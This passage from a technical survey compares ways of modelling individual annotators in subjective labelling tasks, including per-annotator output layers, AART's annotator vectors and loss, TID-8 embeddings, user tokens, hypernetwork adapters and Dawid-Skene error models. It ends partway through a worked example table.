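Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed grouping annotators who agree with each other and giving each group one output layer, which Belay and colleagues built in 2026. Pooling the labels of a group's members is a stronger reason for grouping than saving computation, which was the original reason. Some datasets have over 8,000 annotators, but 8,000 output layers for two labels contain only about 12 million parameters, while BERT base has more than 100 million.

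### One vector per annotator

Trainable vectors for annotators appeared at about the same time as separate output layers. *Learning Personal Human Biases and Representations for Subjective Tasks* (Kocon, Gruza and colleagues, 2021) tested four personalised models on Wikipedia comments and on opinions rated for ten emotions. All four predicted individual annotators' judgements better than a text-only model. One of them, HuBi-Medium, borrows from recommender systems, which learn a vector for each customer. It gives each annotator a vector of random values, trains that vector with the rest of the model, and multiplies it element by element with the text's vector.

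*What if Ground Truth is Subjective?* (Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, measured how much such a vector adds. In one of its datasets, 4,053 people judged whether Wikipedia comments were aggressive. A text-only model trained on every individual label had an F1 of 52.7 for the aggressive label. Adding a statistic for how far each person's labels departed from the average raised it to 60.5. HuBi-Medium, which learns 50 numbers per person, reached 65.5, so the vectors captured more than a general tendency to see aggression.

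They also helped where labels were scarce. In a hate speech dataset with 7,912 annotators, each person rated about 17 comments on ten scales. The text-only model explained 35.5% of the variance in these ratings, compared with 37.9% for the version with the statistic and 41.0% for HuBi-Medium.

*Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI* reports that personalisation also helps when some annotators are malicious. Ferdinan and Kocoń simulated an attack on Go Emotions in which up to half of the annotators marked every text containing certain common words as negative. Personalised models predicted the honest annotators' labels better than a text-only model, and their lead grew with the number of attackers. Presumably the model could store much of the attackers' behaviour in the attackers' vectors instead of applying it to everyone.

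Mokhberian and colleagues designed their model, Annotator-Aware Representations for Texts (AART), for crowdsourced datasets in which many annotators each label only a few texts. All annotators share one encoder and one output layer, and each has a vector *e* of the same length as the text's vector *h*. The model adds the two vectors and passes the sum, *h* + *e*, to the output layer. All annotators' labels train this layer, so predictions for someone with three labels no longer depend on a layer trained on only those three.

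Addition limits what the model can learn about a person. Mokhberian and colleagues describe the output layer as a single fully connected layer. Let *w* be the difference between its weights for "offensive" and "not offensive", and *c* the difference between its constants. The model's score for "offensive" is then

*w*·(*h* + *e*) + *c* = *w*·*h* + *w*·*e* + *c*.

For a given annotator, *w*·*e* is the same for every text, so the 768 numbers in *e* affect predictions only through a single number, which raises or lowers the predicted probability that the annotator will call any text offensive. If the model treats annotator 1 as harder to offend than annotator 2 on one tweet, it has to do so on all of them. It cannot learn that annotator 1 tolerates jokes about nationalities but not jokes about Covid. A separate output layer for each annotator could learn this, given enough labels.

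For MultiDomain Agreement, the vectors contain 819 × 768 numbers, or about 629,000, however many labels there are. Separate output layers would contain about 1.26 million for two labels and 3.1 million for five. The saving matters little for memory, because the encoder has over 120 million parameters. But using vectors reduces flexibility much more than these counts suggest, because on a yes-or-no question AART can adjust only one number per person, while a separate layer can adjust 769.

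### A loss with three parts

AART's training minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ ‖*e*‖ + α Σ L(*a*, *a*′).

The first part of the loss, cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for wrong predictions on individual labels. The second part adds up the lengths of all the annotators' vectors. The third, the contrastive term, covers pairs of annotators who labelled the same text. λ and α weight the last two parts.

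The length penalty produces partial pooling, which lets annotators differ but draws those with few labels towards what everyone has in common. An annotator whose vector is zero gets the shared layer's prediction, *w*·*h* + *c*. Suppose this prediction implies that two people will each call 30% of their tweets offensive, but both call 60% offensive. One has labelled 10 tweets and the other 100. The cross-entropy pulls each vector away from zero in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected number of "offensive" labels, which is 3 for the first person and 30 for the second. The penalty pulls vectors of the same length back with the same force, so the second person's vector moves further from zero, even though both people call tweets offensive at the same rate.

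The penalty uses the vector's length rather than its square, so its pull toward zero does not weaken as the vector gets shorter. If the labels pull the vector away from zero more weakly than λ, its best value is exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty would only shorten it. It is unclear how much AART's results depend on the penalty, because Mokhberian and colleagues chose λ from 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a λ of 0 turns the penalty off.

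Xu and Jurgens use "partial pooling" more broadly, to include models with separate output layers, because the annotators share an encoder. But those models don't pull the annotators' output layers towards one another. Adding a penalty on each layer's distance from the average layer would do so, and would help annotators with few labels without any annotator vectors. AART's advantage over separate layers therefore can't be credited to the vectors alone.

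The contrastive term draws together the vectors of people who gave a text the same label and pushes apart those of people who gave it different ones. For annotators *a* and *a*′ who agreed, it is

L(*a*, *a*′) = −ln [ exp(−*d*(*a*, *a*′)/τ) / Σ exp(−*d*(*a*, *k*)/τ) ],

where *d* is the squared distance between two vectors, *k* runs over *a*′ and everyone who disagreed with *a*, and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. On the tweet about German tourists, annotators 1 and 3 answered 0 and the others answered 1. If all four of the others are at a squared distance of 0.07 from annotator 1, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss for annotators 1 and 3 is 1.39. If training moves annotators 2, 4 and 5 out to 0.21, the loss falls to 0.34.

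When five people label each tweet, each label gives four such comparisons, so someone with 30 labels gets 120. But the comparisons are cruder than the labels because they leave out what the text was about. They also position the vectors in all 768 dimensions, while predictions on a yes-or-no question depend only on *w*·*e*. The term can therefore make the vectors better reflect who agrees with whom without improving the predictions.

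### What AART achieved

Besides MultiDomain Agreement, Mokhberian and colleagues tested AART on two smaller datasets. In the irony corpus EPIC, 74 annotators from five English-speaking countries gave 192 labels each to replies on Twitter and Reddit. In the Racial Bias corpus, 334 annotators gave 35 labels each, judging whether tweets from a set of 1,309 offended them personally.

The encoder was RoBERTa, and the small Racial Bias corpus used a version that other researchers had already trained to detect offensive language. Half of the texts went into training and a quarter into the test set. If an annotator would have been missing from the training data, their labels were moved there, so the test includes only annotators seen in training. The scores below are averages over ten runs with different random splits. F1 is out of 100.

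| Dataset | Score | Text-only, majority labels | Separate layers | AART without contrastive term | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | Annotator-level F1 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| | Global F1 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| | Disagreement correlation | – | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| | Consensus-label F1 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| EPIC (irony) | Annotator-level F1 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
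| | Global F1 | 60.2 | 66.8 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| | Disagreement correlation | – | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | Consensus-label F1 | 64.1 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Racial Bias | Annotator-level F1 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| | Global F1 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| | Disagreement correlation | – | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| | Consensus-label F1 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.0 |

AART's clearest gain is on MultiDomain Agreement, where its annotator-level F1 is 2.9 points higher than the text-only model's and 7.8 points higher than that of the model with separate output layers. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points. On Racial Bias, AART scores 2.5 points higher than the text-only model, but its own scores varied by 3.2 points between runs.

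On irony, AART's lead over the text-only model is 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs, and separate layers did slightly better on the other three scores. The irony annotators each had close to 192 labels, so none of them was short of data. AART's lead over separate layers in annotator-level F1 shrinks to 2.4 points on this dataset, as expected if AART mainly helps annotators with few labels.

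The contrastive term made almost no difference on MultiDomain Agreement. On irony, it raised annotator-level F1 by 3.2 points, mostly by making training reliable. It reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.9 points to 0.9.

AART's lead over the text-only model may overstate how much the vectors contribute, because AART was trained on all the individual labels and the text-only model on only one majority label per text. Kanclerz and colleagues avoided this difference by training their text-only model on individual labels too.

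Predicting individual annotators' labels did not reduce accuracy on consensus labels. When Mokhberian and colleagues took the majority of AART's predictions for each text, the F1 was within about a point of the text-only model's on all three datasets, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

On Racial Bias, as on MultiDomain Agreement, the accuracy gap for annotators with few labels was smaller with AART than with separate layers. It was 0.03 instead of 0.07, though it varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. The irony gaps, 0.03 and 0.02, mean little because the annotators there had labelled nearly equal amounts. For annotators who often dissent from the majority, AART did no better than separate layers. The two gaps on Racial Bias were 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the text-only model.

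To find out what the vectors represent, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 invented annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. After training, they projected all the vectors onto a plane. The two invented groups were clearly separated, and the real annotators were also arranged by how often they agreed with the majority.

Each invented annotator labelled an eighth of the texts, which on MultiDomain Agreement is about 1,200 tweets, or 20 times the average per annotator. The test therefore shows what the vectors can represent when labels are plentiful, but not what they represent for annotators who label only a few texts. A clear separation on the plane also doesn't mean that AART predicts the contrarians' answers well. To do that, it would have to reverse its judgement of every text for one person, which it can't do by adding a constant to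 the score.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) compares a newer model's scores with AART's published scores on the same three datasets. The newer model keeps RoBERTa's original weights fixed and trains a small second network that uses an annotator's vector to compute adjustments to RoBERTa's layers. It has about 5.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 124.9 million for AART.

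| Dataset | Annotator-level F1 (AART / newer model) | Global F1 | Disagreement correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 69.7 / 70.2 | 77.4 / 78.1 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
| EPIC (irony) | 59.7 / 53.2 | 66.2 / 65.1 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
| Racial Bias | 71.1 / 73.8 | 80.0 / 76.2 | 0.54 / 0.66 |

The newer model reproduces disagreement better on all three datasets, but on irony its annotator-level F1 is below even the text-only model's 58.6. The Racial Bias results aren't fully comparable because Ignatev and colleagues used the standard RoBERTa rather than the version trained on offensive language. They also report that their model trains at about 0.25 steps per second, compared with 4 for an ordinary classifier.

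## How the annotator's vector is combined with the text

AART adds an annotator's vector to the text's vector. On a yes-or-no question, this reduces everything the model has learned about a person to one number. Other models multiply the two vectors, or feed the annotator's vector into the encoder along with the words. Xu and Jurgens write all of these in one form, p(*y* | *h*, *e*) = softmax(φ(*h*, *e*)), where φ combines text and annotator and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The choice of φ limits which differences between people a model can learn, however many labels it is trained on.

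### What each combination can express

Suppose a text's vector *h* has only two numbers. The first is 1 for jokes about nationalities and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for jokes about Covid and 0 otherwise. The shared output layer multiplies each number by 2 and adds a constant of −1, so either kind of joke gets a score of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of "offensive". One annotator has labelled ten jokes of each kind and found all the Covid jokes offensive but none of the nationality jokes.

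If the model adds the vectors before a single linear output layer, as AART does, the annotator's vector *e* shifts the score of every text by the same amount, *We*, where *W* is the layer's weights. The model therefore ranks texts by offensiveness in the same order for everyone, and annotators differ only in the threshold above which a text counts as offensive. In this example, the shift with the lowest training penalty is −1, which gives both kinds of joke a probability of 50%. The model's predictions for these jokes are no better than chance, even though the annotator's answers were perfectly consistent.

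Addition is less restrictive when there are more labels, because *We* contains one number per label. Only the differences between scores matter, so a five-point sentiment scale leaves four free numbers per person. These can represent a person's tendency to avoid the extremes, but not a tendency to do so only when the subject is politics. Adding a hidden layer with a nonlinear step between the sum and the output removes the restriction, because the effect of *e* then depends on *h*.

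HuBi-Medium multiplies the vectors element by element, which gives a score of *w*·(*h* ∘ *e*) + *c*, where ∘ is the element-by-element product. This equals (*w* ∘ *e*)·*h* + *c*, so each annotator in effect has their own weights. If *e* is (0, 1.5) for the annotator above, nationality jokes score −1 and Covid jokes score 2, which gives probabilities of 27% and 88%. On a yes-or-no question, a product with a full-length vector can express everything that a separate output layer can, except a constant for each annotator, which a model can add separately.

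A third option is to feed *e* into the encoder. In a transformer such as BERT, each layer updates a token's vector by drawing on the other tokens. The weight that the first token gives to word *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q* comes from the first token's vector, *k*ⱼ comes from the word's vector, and *d* is the number of dimensions in each. If the model adds *e* to the first token's vector, *q* gains a term *Qe*, where *Q* is a trained matrix. Leaving aside a normalisation step, this multiplies the weight of word *j* by exp(*Qe*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*). The model can then give more weight to "Germans" for one annotator and to "worst" for another, and later layers can build on that difference.

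| Combination | Score for "offensive" | What can differ between annotators | Encoder runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *w*·*h* + *w*·*e* + *c* | One constant | 1 |
| Product | (*w* ∘ *e*)·*h* + *c* | The weight of each text feature | 1 |
| Separate output layer | *w*ₐ·*h* + *c*ₐ | The weights and the constant | 1 |
| Vector fed into the encoder | *w*·*h*(*x*, *e*) + *c* | How the encoder reads the text | 1 per annotator |

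The last column matters in practice because predicting how all 819 annotators of MultiDomain Agreement would label one tweet takes one encoder run with the first three designs and 819 with the fourth. More flexible designs also need more labels, since 60 yes-or-no labels are enough to estimate one constant fairly well, but not 768 separate weights.

### Annotator embeddings and annotation embeddings

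Deng and colleagues, who assembled the TID-8 collection, feed information about the annotator into the encoder in two forms. The first is an ordinary annotator embedding. For the second, which they call an annotation embedding, the model learns one vector for each possible label, then averages the vectors of all the labels the person gave to other training items.

On a yes-or-no question this average has a simple form. If *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the vectors for "not offensive" and "offensive", and *s* is the share of the person's other labels that are "offensive", the annotation embedding is

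(1 − *s*)*v*₀ + *sv*₁.

With yes-or-no labels, the annotator's vector therefore records only how often the person says yes. Two people who each call 30% of their tweets offensive get nearly the same vector, even if they never agree about a tweet. With five labels, it records how often the person chooses each one.

The input can still reveal the label to be predicted even when that label is left out. If an annotator has given five labels, two of them "offensive", the share of "offensive" among the remaining four is 0.25 when the model has to predict one of those two, and 0.5 when it has to predict one of the other three. A model that can also recognise the annotator from their embedding could learn to use this difference in training, but it would not help on new items.

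Before adding either vector to the text, the model multiplies it by a weight. For the annotator embedding, the weight is

α = (*W*ₛ*s̄*)·(*W*ₐ*e*),

where *s̄* is the average of the text's input vectors and *W*ₛ and *W*ₐ are trained matrices. α is a single number that depends on both the text and the person. It could be large for a tweet containing words about Covid and close to zero for one about nationalities. Even with a linear output layer, adding α*e* instead of *e* would allow strictness to vary by subject, because the shift in the score would be α(*w*·*e*).

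The model adds α*e* to the embedding of the special token that BERT places before every text. The encoder then processes the whole sequence as usual, and the model uses that token's final vector for classification. On MultiDomain Agreement, the annotator vectors and the two matrices together contain about 1.8 million numbers, less than 2% of the size of BERT base.

### Results on TID-8

The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT base on the five TID-8 datasets with many annotators, averaged over ten runs. All test annotators also appear in the training data. The "favourite label" baseline ignores the text and always predicts the label that the annotator used most in training.

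| Dataset | Favourite label | Text-only | ID written into the text | Annotation embedding | Annotator embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 61.7 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Go Emotions | 41.3 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Humor | 45.7 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| CommitmentBank | 25.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| Sentiment Analysis | 49.5 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 |

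The text-only model here was trained on individual labels, so these comparisons better isolate the value of knowing the annotator than AART's comparison with a majority-label model did. Accuracy gains ranged from 17.5 points on sentiment, through 7 on emotions, to less than 2 on offensiveness. Macro F1 on offensiveness rose somewhat more, from 72.1 to 75.4 with the annotation embedding.

Most of the improvement seems to come from how often each annotator uses each label. The annotation embedding contains no other information about the person, yet it did best on offensiveness and achieved between 63% and 90% of the largest gain on the other four datasets. On sentiment, always predicting an annotator's most common label was more accurate than the text-only model. The same was true of Toxic Ratings, a dataset outside TID-8, where the most common label scored 55.4, the text-only model 53.2 and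 the model with both embeddings 58.6. Some annotators may use the rating scale differently while feeling much the same about the texts.

The annotator embedding beat the annotation embedding by about 1.5 points on Go Emotions and Humor, which is the best evidence of more individual differences. Deng and colleagues attribute this to emotion and humour being personal. Using both embeddings on Humor was slightly worse than using neither. One reason could be that the answer leaks during training, but the combination worked best on sentiment, where annotators have fewer labels and the leak should be larger.

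Embeddings improved accuracy little or not at all on the three TID-8 datasets with few annotators. Two of these had little disagreement to model. In Friends QIA, which classifies indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, only four of about 5,600 items have more than one label, and the best embedding gained 0.2 points. On Pejorative, which has three annotators, embeddings lowered accuracy by about two points. On HS-Brexit, the annotator embedding raised macro F1, which gives the rare "hateful" label equal importance, from 57.0 to 66.3. Accuracy rose only from 86.9 to 87.8, but it is a poor measure here because always answering "not hateful" also scores 86.9.

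### What the weight and the encoder contribute

Deng and colleagues also trained their models without the weight α. For annotator embeddings with BERT base, removing it reduced accuracy on sentiment from 60.2 to 46.1, slightly below the text-only model, and on CommitmentBank from 44.2 to 40.9. On offensiveness, removing it raised accuracy from 75.7 to 76.9.

Since *e* enters before the encoder, a model without α can already represent an annotator who is stricter on some subjects than on others. The benefit of α therefore probably comes from easier training. The sentiment data has about 40 training labels per annotator, and the model passes over them three times, so each annotator's vector is trained on only about 120 examples, counting repeats. The matrices that produce α are trained on everyone's labels and can magnify small differences between vectors.

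The annotator embedding also improved accuracy with some encoders but not others. With RoBERTa base, it scored 45.6 on sentiment, against 46.4 for the text-only model, and the larger RoBERTa did no better. With DeBERTa V3 large, it scored 68.4, against 48.8 for text only. The annotation embedding beat the text-only model on sentiment with all six encoders, by between 10 and 19 points. It may have been more dependable because label shares already summarize the annotator, while a free vector has to be learned from scratch.

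Given only the text, larger encoders did not predict individual annotators' labels better, since a better reading of the text can't account for differences between annotators. BERT large scored 75.7 on offensiveness and 62.9 on emotions, within a point of BERT base.

### What the clusters represent

The formula for the annotation embedding puts every annotator on a line between *v*₀ and *v*₁, at a position that shows how often they answer "offensive". The annotators would therefore form a spectrum whatever the tweets were about. Deng and colleagues found such a spectrum when they projected the annotation embeddings for MultiDomain Agreement onto a plane. They suggest that it may reflect shared political beliefs, since the tweets are about politically divisive topics, but how often someone answers "offensive" may or may not be related to politics.

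On sentiment, the annotation embeddings formed clusters. Deng and colleagues divided the embeddings into five groups and found that the most over-represented age, income, political identification and other attributes differed between groups. This is weak evidence of a link to demographics, because random groups would also differ somewhat on seven attributes, and the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the plot. The clusters more directly show how annotators use the scale. People who often chose "somewhat negative" also tended to choose "somewhat positive", as we would expect if some annotators avoid the extremes.

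### The gains disappear for new annotators

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70% of the annotators in the training data and the other 30% in the test data. Each test annotator therefore has an untrained annotator embedding and no training labels from which to compute an annotation embedding. Accuracy for BERT base was as follows.

| Dataset | Text-only | Annotation embedding | Annotator embedding | Both |
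|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Go Emotions | 62.9 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Humor | 54.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| CommitmentBank | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment Analysis | 43.9 | 37.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |

They describe the loss on the first four datasets as minimal, which is fair compared with the text-only model, but the whole advantage that knowing the annotator gave in the earlier test is gone. A model that relies more on knowing the annotator can lose more when the annotator is unknown. On sentiment, where that knowledge had helped most, all three models with embeddings did worse than the text-only model and worse than always predicting the most common label, which scores 42.6.

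### Writing an ID and learning a token

Writing the annotator's ID into the text lowered accuracy in Deng's experiments, by 10 points on offensiveness and 8 on sentiment. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) found in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* that a "user token" attached to the text worked better than more complex methods on most of seven datasets. The two studies used different inputs, so their results don't contradict each other.

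Deng's baseline joins the annotator's ID to the text as an ordinary string. The string becomes one or more tokens already in the encoder's vocabulary, with meanings learned in its original training, and different IDs may share some of these tokens. Sarumi and colleagues instead add a new token to the vocabulary for each annotator, with its own randomly initialised vector, and train that vector with the rest of the model. Their user token is therefore an annotator embedding fed into the encoder. It differs from Deng's annotator embedding mainly in having its own position in the sequence instead of being added to the first token.

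The user token and Deng's embeddings produce fairly similar gains on the datasets the two papers share. On HS-Brexit, Deng's embeddings raised macro F1 by 9.3 points over text only, and the user token raised it by 9.0. On MultiDomain Agreement, the gains were 2.6 and 4.7 points. Sarumi and colleagues trained for up to ten passes over the data rather than three, at twice the learning rate, which gives a new vector more chance to become useful.

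They compared the user token with a "composite" embedding of their own. To build it, they separately averaged the vectors of the texts a person labelled positive and those the person labelled negative, joined the two averages, and used the result as the starting value of a token. The next table gives macro F1 on individual labels, with datasets in order of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

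| Dataset | Alpha | Labels per annotator | Text-only | User token | Composite | Composite and user token | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 0.25 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 70.5 |
| GoEmotions | 0.27 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| HS-Brexit | 0.35 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 71.7 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 0.36 | 66 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
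| ArMIS (sexism, in Arabic) | 0.52 | 943 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.58 | 47 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 53.5 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 0.65 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 82.3 |

The user token alone worked best on the four datasets with an alpha below 0.4, and the combination worked best on the three with an alpha above 0.5. Sarumi and colleagues suggest that when annotators agree more, the average of the texts they labelled positive or negative generalises better and is a more useful starting point.

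The evidence for this rule is weak. The user token and the combination differ by at most 0.4 points on six of the seven datasets. The difference on the seventh, Social Chemistry, is 1.9 points, but that dataset also has the most annotators (2,500) and the fewest labels per person, so agreement may not be the cause.

Social Chemistry is also unusual in how it was annotated, which could explain the result. Its "annotators" are Reddit users who chose which posts to comment on, and their comments judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The averages therefore reflect what each user likes to read about. In HS-Brexit, all six people labelled the same tweets, so their averages differ only because of the tweets they disagreed on, and the model may be unable to tell the people apart. The composite embedding alone was indeed within about a point of the text-only model on every dataset except Social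 Chemistry.

Separate output layers did worse than the user token on every dataset, even the Gab Hate Corpus, where each annotator has thousands of labels, so a shortage of labels can't be the reason. Giving the encoder information about the annotator may let the model capture useful differences that an output layer cannot express. However, the separate-layer model used BERT, while the others used SBERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences, so part of the 6-point gap may come from the difference in encoders.

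### How many labels a user token needs

Sarumi and colleagues also trained models on about 3,000 subsets of these datasets. When they varied the number of labels per annotator, that number had a correlation of 0.47 with the gain over the text-only model. On most datasets, the gain levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator. MultiDomain Agreement, Social Chemistry, CommitmentBank and Sentiment Analysis each average fewer than 70, well below that level.

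Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the number of labels had no significant effect, but they compared different people within a dataset and measured the size of the error, not the gain from knowing the annotator. Their finding is therefore compatible with Sarumi's, which is more relevant to deciding how many labels to collect from each person.

### Annotators that attend to the text

A model can use each annotator's vector to select the parts of the input that matter for that person, instead of adding the vector to a token. Sullivan, Yasin and Jacobs (2023), in *University at Buffalo at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, tried this on ConvAbuse, which has eight annotators. Their model combines each annotator's vector with information from the other annotators' vectors and then from the conversation, and pools the results to predict the distribution of the group's labels. F1 was 0.92 with this interaction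 and 0.63 without it. But changing only the encoder's training data lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.72, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. For MultiDomain Agreement, they left individual annotators out of the model because most had provided too few labels.

QuMAB extends the idea to individual predictions. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *QuMAB*, give each annotator a trainable vector called a query. The queries exchange information through self-attention, then each query draws on the regions of an image (or the frames of a video) through cross-attention. If region *j* has vectors *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ, annotator *a* gets the representation

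*h*ₐ = Σ *w*ₐⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ₐⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ₐ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*).

Each annotator has their own classifier, which turns *h*ₐ into a label. If this design were applied to text, two annotators could base their judgements on different words, as they can when the annotator's vector is fed into the encoder. The computationally heavy encoder would still run only once per text, because the queries enter after it.

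Zhang and colleagues tested QuMAB on 4,300 street photographs that ten people rated on five qualities, and on about 5,200 video clips in which 13 people labelled emotions. The table gives accuracy averaged over annotators and, for the photographs, also over the five qualities.

| Version | Street photographs | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and separate classifiers only | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| QuMAB with one shared classifier | 0.52 | 0.61 |
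| QuMAB without self-attention between annotators | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Full QuMAB | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Self-attention between annotators adds about 10 points on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues think it helps stop the queries from fitting one person's labels too closely, much as partial pooling does. When they removed 40% of the labels, their model's accuracy on the videos fell from 0.84 to 0.66, while that of PADL, the strongest competing method, fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

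On video, QuMAB reached 0.92 to 0.95 for the ten people with about 1,000 labels each but, oddly, only 0.40 to 0.61 for the three with more than 5,000. The other models show the same pattern, so the cause is probably in the data. This gap makes the average of 0.84 hard to interpret. Even the people with the fewest labels in these datasets have about 16 times as many as the average annotator in MultiDomain Agreement, so it is unclear whether QuMAB would work on sparsely labelled text.

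### Adapters generated for each annotator

The hypernetwork compared with AART in the previous section changes the encoder itself. Ignatev and colleagues keep each of RoBERTa's original weight matrices *W* fixed and add a correction *BA*, called a low-rank adapter, so that *W*′ = *W* + *BA*. *B* has two columns and *A* has two rows, so correcting a 768-by-768 matrix takes 3,072 numbers instead of about 590,000. The hypernetwork computes *A* and *B* from a vector for the annotator and a vector for the layer.

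For an input *z*, the corrected layer gives *Wz* + *B*(*Az*). *A* reduces the input to two numbers, and *B* turns them into a change in the output. This change depends on the text, whereas a sum adds the same *We* to every text. For example, if *A* responded to jokes about nationalities, the correction would apply mainly to texts that contain such jokes.

A separate adapter for each annotator would have about 660,000 parameters, or about 540 million for 819 annotators. The hypernetwork has about 6 million in total, and each new annotator adds little more than one vector. On HS-Brexit, which has only six annotators, separately trained adapters did no better than those the hypernetwork generated.

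The extra flexibility has so far improved results little. On MultiDomain Agreement, the adapters barely outperformed AART, which can learn only one number per person on this dataset. The adapters' accuracy was 80.1, compared with 75.1 for Deng's annotator embedding with the same encoder, but Ignatev and colleagues copied the 75.1 from Deng's paper, which splits the data differently. On HS-Brexit, the adapters' F1 was 58.3, below the 64.6 of Deng's text-only model, and it varied by 9.8 points between runs.

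The model is also sensitive to training settings. With a higher learning rate or less dropout, it often learned to predict only the majority label. Ignatev and colleagues chose their settings on the irony corpus EPIC, yet EPIC is the dataset where the model's annotator-level F1 fell below a text-only model's.

A large language model can condition on a person without a trained vector or adapter. The prompt contains texts the person has labelled, with their labels, followed by the new text, and the model's weights don't change. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that this predicts individual annotators' labels effectively, and that combining the predictions gives competitive soft labels. The examples enter before the first layer, as a user token does, so they can affect how the model processes every word of the new text. Unlike an annotation embedding, they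 also keep each text paired with the person's label, so a model could in principle infer that someone tolerates jokes about nationalities but not about Covid.

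## Telling a different opinion from a mistake

An annotator embedding captures any regular pattern in a person's labels. Someone who marks every tweet "not offensive" to finish sooner gets an accurate vector, and so does someone who finds very little offensive. AART's invented contrarian annotators got their own region of the embedding space, although their labels reflected no real opinion. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. But a systematic pattern isn't always an opinion, so a model that predicts individual labels well may partly be predicting mistakes.

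### Opinions, slips and systematic errors

Two tests help separate a different opinion from a mistake. The first is whether the annotator would give the same label again after forgetting their original answer. The second is whether they would stand by the label after seeing what they might have missed. A stable opinion passes both tests. A random slip, such as a misclick, fails the first. A systematic error, such as misreading the instructions and swapping the two labels throughout, passes the first but fails the second.

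Consistency doesn't rule out spam, because a spammer who always answers "no" repeats their labels perfectly. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the true label. This means that their sensitivity (the share of positive items they label "yes") and specificity (the share of negative items they label "no") add up to 1. Someone who always answers "no" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. If only 10% of the texts are offensive, this person is right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone wouldn't expose them. But the definition also fits a sincere annotator who finds nothing in the sample offensive. The two give identical labels, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as reading times or explanations.

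Whether a reader who misses irony has made a mistake depends on what annotators are asked. The reader's label is wrong if the question is whether the writer meant to be ironic, but accurate if the question is whether the reply seems ironic to the reader. The sarcasm corpus that Leonardelli and colleagues used in 2025 includes ratings by the people who wrote the replies, so researchers can compare observers' ratings with the writer's intention. Even a clear misreading can be worth predicting, for instance if a company wants to know which jokes its customers will take literally.

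A coordinated minority is even harder to distinguish from people who independently hold the same opinion. Ten annotators might agree in advance to mark every criticism of a politician as offensive. They would repeat those labels and defend them, so they would pass both tests. Ten strangers who share a political outlook could produce the same labels, and the labels don't record whether each person would have given that answer alone.

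### One true label and unreliable annotators

The older statistical approach avoids these questions by assuming that every item has one true label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers and nobody knew the right one. Let π(*k*) be the share of items whose true label is *k*, and θₐ(*k*, *l*) the probability that annotator *a* answers *l* when the truth is *k*. If annotators err independently of one another, the probability that an item's true label *z* is *k* is

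P(*z* = *k* | labels) ∝ π(*k*) × ∏ θₐ(*k*, *y*ₐ),

where the product runs over the item's annotators and *y*ₐ is the label each one gave.

The error rates are unknown at the start, so the method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. It typically starts from the majority labels and estimates each annotator's error rates by counting how often they disagree with those labels. It then uses the error rates to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

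*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's label differs from the majority vote. Label A is correct for 20% of items and label B for 80%. Three annotators judge one item.

| Annotator | Answer | Probability of this answer if A is true | Probability of this answer if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
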